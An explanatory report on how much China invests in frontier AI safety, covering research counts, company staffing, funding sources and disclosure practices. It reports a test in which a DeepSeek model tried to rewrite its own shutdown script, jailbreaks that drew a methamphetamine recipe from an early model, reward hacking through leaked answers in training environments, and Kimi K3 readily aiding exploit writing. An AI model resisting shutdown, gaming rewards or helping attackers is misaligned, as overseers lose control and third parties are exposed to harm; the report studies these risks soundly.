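# Frontier AI safety investment in China and how it may respond to stronger models and more frequent incidents

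## What is frontier safety investment, and who makes it in China?

Frontier AI safety investment in China is the staff, computing power and money that Chinese companies, state laboratories and universities devote to preventing severe harm from their most capable general-purpose AI models. "Frontier" refers to the few most capable models at a given time. The main harms are large-scale misuse, in which people use a model to carry out attacks they otherwise could not, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

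Frontier AI safety is a new subject in China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including the start-up DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) found these strongly similar to industry pledges elsewhere. By the middle of 2026, Chinese models were close to the best American ones on some measures. GLM-5.2, from the start-up Zhipu, matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at completing long tasks on their own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot, took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its July release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). That autumn, ByteDance's AI lab set up a safety department and DeepSeek published a risk policy. How much new investment this activity involved depends heavily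 on what one counts.

### Misuse and loss of control

The Carnegie Endowment noted that users could easily word requests to get past an early DeepSeek model's refusals, known as jailbreaking, and that the model reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. A drug recipe is a minor harm by frontier standards, but the damage from a jailbreak depends on the model's capabilities. A model that can find unknown software flaws or help modify a pathogen could fail in the same way.

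In a loss-of-control test in late November 2026, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time, or 12% when the provider's safety filters were running, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Because this happened under test conditions, it is evidence of a tendency, not of an actual loss of control. DeepSeek's own policy makes a related distinction between a model that can deceive and one that can deceive and is inclined to, as 刘 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

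Misuse and loss of control call for different work. To guard against misuse, a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its answers and watches for suspicious accounts. Guarding against loss of control requires testing how the model behaves when nobody seems to be watching and limiting what an AI agent can access. A developer or a government can fund one kind of work and neglect the other. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, while the think tank's own tests found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

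DeepSeek and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) use "systemic risk" differently. DeepSeek uses it interchangeably with "frontier risk" to cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (每日经济新闻, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*, 2026). The report uses it for effects on jobs and human autonomy, and classifies most of DeepSeek's list under malicious use and malfunctions.

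### Open weights and staged release

The gap between 40% and 12% matters especially in China because many of the leading Chinese developers release open-weight models for free. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that training produces. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can then work entirely outside the developer's own app or programming interface. The safety filters run on the developer's servers and are not included in the download, so people who run the weights themselves use the model without those filters.

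The developer also cannot take the weights back after publishing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for opening models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, points out that others can retrain a published model to get around its safeguards. An open-weight developer therefore has to do and pay for nearly all of its safety work before publication, while a company that only hosts its model can add a filter after it notices a problem.

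One response is staged release, in which the developer opens a model to more users, or publishes its weights, in steps with safety checks between them. DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for its online service and for the weights. It also compares each model with rivals in each of four risk areas. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model can be released after an ordinary safety assessment. One that equals or beats that rival needs extra risk analysis, mitigation and approval from an ethics committee. One that reaches the level of the best closed models also needs a demonstrated margin of safety. MiniMax, another start-up, instead restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model in December 2026 and said it would offer them to a limited set of Chinese research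 institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

### Inputs and outputs

Safety investment means the staff, computing power and money that go into safety work. The clearest recent example comes from ByteDance, whose AI lab, Seed, advertised in October 2026 for ten researchers to join a new Alignment & Preparedness team. Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported. There is no figure for the team's budget.

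Members of ByteDance's existing Responsible AI team, and some employees from its Chat team, were to move into the new department, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Counting the whole department as new investment would therefore include people already on the payroll, some of whom may have been doing similar work under another name. The ten vacancies, once filled, will be a better measure of what ByteDance added.

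Outputs are research papers, safeguards, and system cards (a developer's published documents on a model's abilities, risks, tests and protections). They are far easier to see than inputs, but they are only a rough guide to spending. A few people could write a 12-page policy summary like DeepSeek's, and signing a pledge takes even less work. Carrying out the policy requires much more, because DeepSeek has promised to remove the external filters from every model it plans to publish and retest it in all four risk areas, which takes staff and computing power each time.

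Paper counts are also an unreliable measure of investment. Concordia's count of Chinese frontier safety papers has risen since mid-2025, but nobody has matching figures for targeted funding (EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). University groups could push that count up without any company spending more. The count can also miss investment, since a lab may hire a good team and publish nothing for a year.

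### Content security is a different job

Chinese developers also do a great deal of work that is called safety but is meant to ensure content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese rules on politics, legality and public order. The two are easy to confuse because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". Political requirements have increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI, according to research cited by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026). China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that American and Chinese developers can appear to agree on safeguards while differing in this way about their purpose.

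DeepSeek's models suggest that a developer's ability to keep a model on the official line does not guarantee an ability to keep it from helping criminals. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that when researchers asked one DeepSeek model about Uyghur detention camps, it claimed there was no evidence that they existed. Content security is meant to produce answers like this. An earlier DeepSeek model reportedly produced the methamphetamine recipe. The comparison is rough because these were different models.

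The same split can exist within a company's staff. A developer might have 300 compliance employees who prepare the filings regulators require before a public launch, write test questions on forbidden topics, keep lists of blocked words and handle complaints. Two other employees might check whether the model can help someone build a weapon or will interfere with its own shutdown. A newspaper could accurately report a safety workforce of 302. If the company hired 100 more compliance staff, that figure would rise by about a third with no increase in frontier safety investment.

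Job titles and department names don't show how much frontier safety work a company does. Two months before the Seed unit appeared, ByteDance had reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, on a level with Seed itself, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that a state-led project is building a safety benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Those are real problems, but mostly of reliability and data protection rather than frontier safety.

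Some work both protects public order and prevents misuse, such as a filter that blocks bomb-making instructions. The same engineers may maintain this filter and the political ones. The workable rule is to count work by the harm it targets and estimate the split for shared tools.

### Who does the work

Three of the most important developers are large technology groups with other businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company in Hangzhou, makes the Qwen models. Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao. It founded Seed in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

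The start-ups depend much more directly on their models for income. DeepSeek, also in Hangzhou, became famous abroad with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and still publishes its model weights under a permissive licence. Moonshot and Zhipu are Beijing companies with roots in Tsinghua University. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM series. MiniMax is based in Shanghai.

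Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, is the most prominent research body outside the companies. It builds its own models and co-wrote China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. Most groups that publish on frontier safety are at universities. These university groups can study alignment and design tests, but they do not decide when companies such as Alibaba release models.

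Several parts of government are involved in AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the filing regime for public AI services, and a standards committee called TC260 issues the national AI safety governance framework. The Commerce Ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

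Much of what outsiders know about all these bodies comes from Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, said in an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that it helps set standards, advises government bodies, helps leading AI companies write safety frameworks, and organises international dialogue. It also publishes a regular survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, and runs a platform that tests models for frontier risks.

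Concordia takes part in the field it measures. It wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and DeepSeek's policy refers to its red lines. Concordia tested DeepSeek's model about a week before the policy came out. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Concordia's staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco on China's approach to safety, and that Google DeepMind has joined discussions Concordia hosts.

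Concordia AI has reasons to overstate both how seriously Chinese labs take safety and how dangerous their models are. The first supports its diplomacy, and the second supports its case for more testing. It also needs to stay on working terms with the companies and officials it writes about. But it does publish unwelcome results. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists a May 2026 post reporting that safety against loss of control had stagnated, and an August post reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Its paper counts and test scores deserve more confidence than its interpretations of companies' intentions, because other people can repeat the counts.

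### Three versions of the forecasting question

"Will China invest more in frontier safety?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether investment will rise in absolute terms, with more people, computing power and money. The second is whether the safety share will rise, meaning the fraction of a developer's or the country's AI research effort that goes to frontier safety. The third is whether either increase will keep pace with the risk.

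Absolute safety investment equals total research effort multiplied by the share devoted to safety. If total effort doubles, absolute investment rises as long as the share falls by less than half. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of all its departments, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). A company that doubled every department would have twice the safety staff but the same safety share.

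Keeping pace is harder to judge, because it depends on how much safety work the new models need. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, and the four who work on frontier safety are enough. The company then doubles to 400 researchers and builds stronger models. Holding risk at its old level would now take twelve safety researchers.

| Safety staff after the doubling | Change in absolute investment | Safety share (2% before) | Keeps pace with risk? |
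|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Up by half | 1.5% | No |
| 8 | Doubles | 2% | No |
| 10 | Up two and a half times | 2.5% | No |
| 12 | Triples | 3% | Yes |

The company with ten safety staff would still be two people short even though its headcount and share were both going up, so someone who looked only at those two measures could wrongly conclude that it had enough.

If a funding squeeze cut capability research more than safety research, the safety share would rise even as absolute investment fell. The national share could drop without any company changing how it divides its spending, if the developers that spend the smallest share on safety grew fastest. And if AI systems take over much of the testing, a team of six might do the work of twelve, so a company could keep pace while its safety share fell.

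In practice, nobody can observe the "twelve" in the table. The nearest substitutes are test results, such as how often models comply with dangerous requests or interfere with their own shutdown, compared with how capable the models have become. Timing also matters for open-weight developers, because safety staff who join six months after a model's weights are released can do very little about that model.

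## How much does China invest now, and who pays for it?

Nobody has published a total for China's frontier safety investment. The available evidence is a count of research papers, one rough guess at company staffing, a few job advertisements and some national figures on charitable giving. This evidence suggests that a few hundred people work on frontier safety. Most work at universities, largely on public money, and each leading company has perhaps five to ten specialists. Independent organisations seem to have very little money.

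### Counting papers

The best-documented proxy for investment is Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers on frontier safety. In the 2026 edition of its survey, released on 14 July, Concordia counted 57 papers for April 2026, up from around 36 for June 2025, as EconoTimes reported. Concordia also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

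An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gives some history.

| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | Around 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The later figures are less reliable than the earlier six-month averages because they cover single months, and one busy month can distort them. A change in the counting rules would matter more. In 2024 Concordia counted both preprints (papers posted before peer review) and published papers, provided that Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on large models or on AI models for scientific research. If the 2026 edition relaxed any of these rules, some of the rise since 2024 comes from that change.

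Concordia has changed a threshold before. It tightened the criteria for its list of key groups, so the list shrank from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, although Concordia saw more groups taking an interest. To qualify in 2024, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. In this field, those places usually go to the people who guided the work. A fixed threshold of three papers also gets easier to meet as everyone publishes more, so the rise from 11 groups to 28 doesn't mean that 17 new teams formed.

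The count also includes some work outside frontier safety. The 2024 edition included papers on watermarking AI text and detecting deepfakes, which mostly concern fraud and misinformation, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that tests models partly on Chinese values such as harmony. But it also included tests for power-seeking, cyberattacks and chemical misuse, which are clearly frontier safety. Nobody has sorted the 57 papers of April 2026 into frontier safety and other work.

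Papers counted as Chinese are not always funded with Chinese money. One of the 11 key groups in 2024 was Microsoft Research Asia, which is funded by an American company. Conversely, Concordia left ByteDance Research off its map of groups in China because the relevant researchers worked in the United States.

### How fast is the count growing?

The number of papers rose 58% in ten months, from 36 to 57. If that pace held, the count would grow about 74% in a full year (1.58 to the power of 12/10) and double roughly every 15 months.

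Two monthly counts give only a rough estimate of growth, though. If papers appear independently at a steady underlying rate, a month expected to have 36 papers will have fewer than 30 or more than 42 about a third of the time by chance alone. Applying the same reasoning to both months gives a 95% range for the true growth rate of about 5% to 186% a year. The number of papers very probably grew, but the counts are consistent with anything from a slow rise to a near-tripling each year.

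The real uncertainty is even wider, because papers do not appear independently. Researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, and one laboratory may post four papers in a week. June and April also fall at different points in the conference calendar. Comparing April 2026 with April 2025 would remove that difference, and comparing two six-month averages would be better still.

The longer history is more convincing. The count nearly quadrupled between the middle of the 2024 edition's six-month window and April 2026, a little over two years, which is growth of about 83% a year. Since the starting figure rests on some 90 papers, chance variation alone would give a range of only 57% to 113%. So if Concordia kept its counting rules roughly constant, Chinese frontier safety research has been growing by well over half each year.

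Growth in safety papers does not show that safety is taking up a larger share of Chinese AI research, because the growth rate for all Chinese AI research is missing. China already publishes more AI research than any other country, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), an account of Stanford University's annual AI Index. If all Chinese AI research grew by 30% a year, 74% growth in safety papers would raise their share by about a third. If safety papers had really grown by only 5%, their share would fall by about a fifth.

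The right comparison is probably with research on large models, which has surely grown faster than AI research as a whole. Concordia's count excludes papers on smaller models, so it rises when existing researchers switch to large ones. For example, a university group that used to study how to fool small image classifiers and then switched to language models, as much of the field did, would enter the count for the first time with the same staff, the same grant and much the same subject. Some of the growth since 2023 must come from such switches, though nobody knows how much.

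Papers are also getting easier to produce. A group that uses AI tools to write code and run experiments can publish more without hiring anyone, so a 74% increase in papers could accompany much slower growth in staff or funding.

### Safety staff inside the companies

The one estimate of company staffing comes from a funding pitch, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November. It estimates that the main Chinese developers each have five to ten people working on "alignment and harm reduction". Alignment here means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend.

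The two are better placed to know than most outsiders. They run what they describe as one of the largest AI safety communities in China, lab employees often take their courses, and they say they are on good terms with several labs. But their estimate is an aside in brackets, prefaced with "afaik" (as far as I know). They give no method or list of companies, and they don't say whether it would count somebody who spends one day a week testing for jailbreaks. They are also looking for donations, investment and research partners for a team that would work inside the labs, and a low number helps their case.

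ByteDance's Seed lab advertised ten vacancies for its new safety department. Ten hires would be a large expansion for a company with five or ten alignment researchers, but a minor one for a company with 200. The advertisement therefore fits the low estimate, although it would also fit a starting team of 20 or 30.

ByteDance is probably not typical either. In 2024, Concordia already listed its Responsible AI team, which is supplying some of the new department's staff, as a key group for work that included "unlearning" (removing particular knowledge from a trained model). The Chinese outlet The Paper, cited by Yicai Global, reported that Seed is the first frontier lab in China to set up a department of this kind. CMLKevin and Sun write as though every lab had an alignment and safety department, which seems to contradict The Paper's report unless they mean informal teams. If even Seed had to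 advertise for ten people in October 2026, most of its rivals probably have closer to five safety staff than ten.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine leading developers and found published safety results for only 31 of their 857 model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. If each employs five to ten specialists, a rough national figure would be 45 to 90.

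That range counts only specialists, so it leaves out people who do safety work under another title. At DeepSeek, for example, engineers on the ordinary model teams may do the retesting that the company's new policy requires before each open-weight release.

Some work is also hard to classify. CMLKevin and Sun want to fix faulty training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns automatic rewards. A model can often collect the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and a model trained this way may learn to cheat in other work too. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the stored history of changes to a piece of software, where a model could find the answer instead of working it out.

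Repairing those tasks reduces a loss-of-control risk and also makes the model better at its job. A company might reasonably pay for the repairs from its ordinary training budget and never record them as safety spending. But CMLKevin and Sun say labs still assign too few people to the problem, because project leads want their senior researchers working on capabilities and consider delay too costly. If companies underinvest in safety work that also improves the product, they probably underinvest more in safety work that doesn't.

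### Company budgets

The companies could afford to spend far more on safety. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in a round that Tencent backed. CNBC's sources said the total could reach $15 billion. These reports don't mention an amount for safety.

The present safety effort may be small compared with such sums. If a safety researcher at a leading company costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, ten would cost $5 million. If DeepSeek spread $12 billion over three years, those ten researchers would take up about 0.13% of the $4 billion it could spend each year. Doubling the assumed salary or the size of the team would still leave the share well below 1%.

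Company accounts do little to replace these assumptions with facts. Alibaba and Tencent, as listed companies, publish their research and development spending, but accounting rules don't require them to report safety spending separately.

Computing power is the larger unknown, and Seed has promised its new team a large amount of it. Renting 1,000 advanced chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 million a year, more than three times the assumed cost of ten researchers. A company that kept such a promise would spend most of its safety budget on computing, and that spending would not show up in counts of staff or papers.

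### The state and the universities

The state pays for much of the work, because 20 of the 28 key groups are at universities, and the state is the main funder of Chinese professors' salaries, students' stipends and research grants. There is no total for grants in frontier safety. However, authors normally thank their funders at the end of a paper, often giving the grant number, so somebody could use Concordia's database of papers to count how many drew on national grants and how many on company money, and to see whether the mix was changing. This would not show the size of each grant or the fraction that went to safety.

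University funding suits some kinds of safety research. A doctoral student can devise a new jailbreak, build a benchmark or study deception in a model whose weights are public, and Chinese students have an unusually good supply of such models. But students can rarely test a model before its release. The people who do most of this work will also need jobs in a few years. If companies have five safety posts each and independent groups have none, many of these students will end up in capability research.

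Shanghai AI Laboratory has more staff and equipment than a professor's group and can take on larger projects. Besides the risk framework it wrote with Concordia, it has published results from its own tests for frontier risks, which drew on other countries' best practice, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, whose four vice-chairs come from state technical and security institutes. The hours these people put into standards are a form of state spending that research grants and paper counts would not include.

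It is harder to say whether Beijing has put much new money into AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment reported that in 2025 the government was investing heavily in AI development and beginning to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk. The China AI Safety and Development Association's Chinese name describes it as a research network, so it could be running largely on its members' budgets. Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for safety research in early 2024, according to Concordia's survey of that year, but there is no sign that the government has since adopted one.

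Concordia found in 2024 that several influential industry associations had set up committees or projects on AI safety and security, but that these dealt mainly with content and data security.

### Why independent researchers have so little

Some AI safety researchers in China work for neither a company nor the state. In an essay of 5 October 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino described the funding for these independent researchers as "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. Corvino argues that China has little philanthropy for such work and few established full-time posts, so a researcher who wants a career in AI safety has to join an existing institution. An alternative is to start a business selling safety services, but it would need customers willing to pay.

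Corvino's explanation is partly that China's modern charitable sector is young. It emerged after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and its regulation matured only with the Charity Law of 2016, so it has had little time to develop foundations that specialise in obscure technical risks.

But a general shortage of charitable money cannot be the full explanation. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data, as cited by EconoTimes. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of this, or roughly $2 billion. One per cent of that would be about $20 million, enough to support a respectable independent sector. The estimate has no category for AI safety, so some of the money may already go to it, though Corvino's account suggests that independent researchers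 receive hardly any.

Companies gave 77% of the 151 billion yuan in donations, and individuals gave 22%. An independent testing group seeking a large donor in China would therefore mostly approach companies. The technology companies with the most interest in AI would be obvious candidates, but some of them also make the models that the testing group would want to test.

Foreign funders also face legal obstacles. To fund work in China under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit must either register a representative office there or file the work as a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Suppose an American foundation wants to give $300,000 to four researchers in Shanghai who have left their university to test models on their own. Opening an office is a lot of trouble for one grant. If the foundation uses a partner instead, the money must pass through the partner's bank account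 and be accounted for separately.

The most likely partner would be a university, which has a bank account, an accounts department and good standing with officials. But the four researchers would then depend again on the kind of institution they left, and the university could decline to renew the arrangement if their results caused trouble. The law permits foreign funding of AI safety research in China but steers the money towards established institutions, much as Corvino says.

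A Chinese donor avoids those rules but must follow the Charity Law. A 2023 amendment added a statement to Article 4 that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Chinese officials now discuss AI safety openly, so the amendment hardly rules out funding it, but it may make a cautious donor prefer a professor at a well-known university to an unknown group that might publish embarrassing results about a national champion.

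The law is a barrier for foreign donors, and it could stay in place however worried they become. For Chinese donors, the greater problem may be that few have taken an interest. Donors gave billions of yuan to science under the existing law, and a handful of rich people or companies could change the position of independent researchers within a year if they wanted to. Corvino's case would be stronger with examples of Chinese donors who tried to fund this work and could not.

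### A large American grant

A single American grant could pay for all the safety specialists at China's nine leading AI developers for about a year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, with a grant of $36 million. At the $500,000 a head assumed above, that would pay for 72 researchers for a year. The nine Chinese developers together may employ 45 to 90 safety specialists.

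American funding for AI safety may grow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers giving to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock-market listings. If 1% of the added money went to AI safety, that would be about $400 million a year. Independent groups in China have no comparable funding in prospect, and the Overseas NGO Law would make it hard for them to receive much of the American money.

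Stan points out that independent scrutiny of frontier AI in the US is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being checked, a weakness Chinese researchers would recognise. A fall in AI share prices could cut the budgets of the people who check the models.

China can pay a state laboratory to do what a foundation pays Redwood to do, and the tests may be just as good, so the gap in philanthropy doesn't measure the gap between the two countries' total efforts. The two arrangements differ in who can publish an unwelcome result and who is available when a company needs an outsider to investigate.

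### A rough total

These figures allow a crude estimate of total investment. If the paper count rose steadily between June 2025 and April 2026, it averaged about 47 a month, or roughly 560 a year. If each paper takes six to twelve months of full-time work across all its authors, that implies 280 to 560 full-time researchers, most of them students. We assume each costs $60,000 a year, far less than a company researcher.

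| Part of the effort | Full-time researchers | Assumed cost of each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leading developers | 45–90 | $500,000 | $23m–$45m |
| Universities and state laboratories | 280–560 | $60,000 | $17m–$34m |
| Both | 325–650 | | About $40m–$80m |

The estimate counts some company researchers twice because they also write some of the papers. It leaves out independent groups such as Concordia, engineers who test models as a small part of another job, officials who write standards, and all computing power. The true figure could easily be twice as high. The cost per researcher is a guess, which readers can replace if they have a better one.

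Most of the people in the table are university researchers (second row), but most of the salary money goes to company teams (first row). If university research grew by 74% while company teams stayed the same size, spending on salaries would rise by about a third, but the developers would have no additional staff to test models before release. Spending on computing could raise the total faster than hiring in either group. If three companies each gave their safety teams 1,000 chips, they would spend an extra $53 million a year at the rental price assumed earlier, which roughly equals everything in the table.

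## What have Chinese developers done as their models improved?

Chinese developers promised frontier safety work in December 2024 but published very little of it until 2026. Between August and the end of November that year, at least six of them took visible steps. Moonshot clearly gave up some capability by making its new model worse at hacking than it could have been. The other steps are harder to classify. Some probably involved new spending, some mainly produced documents, and some made good business sense anyway.

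### The December 2024 promise

The seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the companies promised to red-team their models by deliberately attacking them to find severe threats. They also promised to be open about their models' abilities and limits, set up internal structures responsible for safety, and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.

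Almost any amount of work would satisfy these promises. A company could say it had red-teamed its model if two employees had tried jailbreaks for a week.

The commitments closely resemble those that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu, signed at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. But the Seoul signatories also agreed to set red lines, which means naming in advance the abilities they would consider too dangerous and saying what they will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments don't include red lines. Singer suggests that they may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

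The omission matters for forecasting because red lines require companies to do more safety work as their models get stronger. Without them, a signatory could improve its models for years before it had to do any extra work on safety.

The promise was voluntary, but companies had some reason to take it seriously. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced a self-discipline pledge that later became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A signatory in 2024 could reasonably have expected that the new promise might also become a basis for regulation.

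### The record up to September 2026

SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases is a baseline for what the nine leading developers disclosed between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Press accounts quote several figures from the count, which are consistent when the categories are kept separate. The two middle rows below are differences between figures that China Economic Review reports.

| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
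|---|---|---|
| Safety results for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety results for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no results matched to that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The widely quoted 3.6% is the sum of the first two rows. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg Opinion column (Thorbecke, 2026), describes it as the share of releases that came with a safety report. This description is too generous, because only nine releases had results by launch day and a published result can be much less than a report.

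Late results are least useful for open-weight models, which people may already have downloaded. They are more useful if the developer launches a model on its own servers first and publishes the weights later, because the results can still arrive before then.

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The 857 releases come to about 95 per company, and many of them must be small models or minor variants that pose no severe risk. A company that released a model in ten sizes and tested only the largest would score 10%. Companies could also have run tests and kept the results private. The figure combines almost six years of releases, so readers can't tell from it whether companies disclosed more after signing the commitments.

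Thorbecke argues that this is now changing, and lists recent steps by five companies. If each had published full results for one new model, the overall share would have risen only to 4.2% (36 of 862). But those would be flagship models, where testing matters most, so it makes more sense to look at the individual cases than to wait for the percentage to change.

### Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

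Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with weak protection against misuse. The British AI Security Institute tested the model together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the US standards agency NIST. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with offensive cyber operations and the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) without objection. According to NIST, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing from Carnegie Mellon University, and beat the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2.

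Three months later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The launch post on the Kimi blog describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the outcome. The model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up this stage.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the launch post, explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

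Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and the software's usual defences are switched on. To pass, the model must get the program to run code chosen by the attacker within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for four models.

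| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Without the data removal, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Maier welcomes the comparison but calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's framing suggests.

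The comparison with DeepSeek is more favorable to Moonshot. K3.1 Pro scores about five points below DeepSeek's open model, but would have scored about five points above it without the removal. If the scores are right, Moonshot chose to give the public a model slightly weaker at hacking than one already available, when it could have released a stronger one.

Removing training data also works better for open-weight models than adding filters or refusals, because users can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Adding the missing knowledge takes more skill and money, since someone has to collect suitable data and train the model on it. However, a model that still solves 81% of the tasks needs little extra training.

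Moonshot hasn't said what any of this cost. Staff had to find the relevant data, remove it and build or run the test. The company also needed a second version of the model for comparison, though this may have been an earlier version it would have trained anyway. If training the second version took 1,000 chips for a month, it would have cost about $1.4 million at the rental price assumed earlier of $2 per chip per hour.

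The 9.5 lost points are also a sacrifice, though not one of staff, computing power or money, because some customers want a model that is good at this work. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports Moonshot's own argument that open models help organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. A security team checking an old program for holes needs many of the same skills as an attacker.

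The general commercial cost of the cut was probably small. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the model to become the world's top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. The model had already passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot could therefore make the cut and stay competitive, but a developer struggling to keep up might find the same decision harder.

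### Tencent and DeepSeek brought in outsiders

Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and said the weights and system cards would follow in the coming days. The 81-page card that followed included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says no other major Chinese AI company had published before.

If Tencent kept to its announced order, Hy4 would count under SemiAnalysis's method as a model whose results came out only after launch. People could still have read the card before deciding whether to download the weights.

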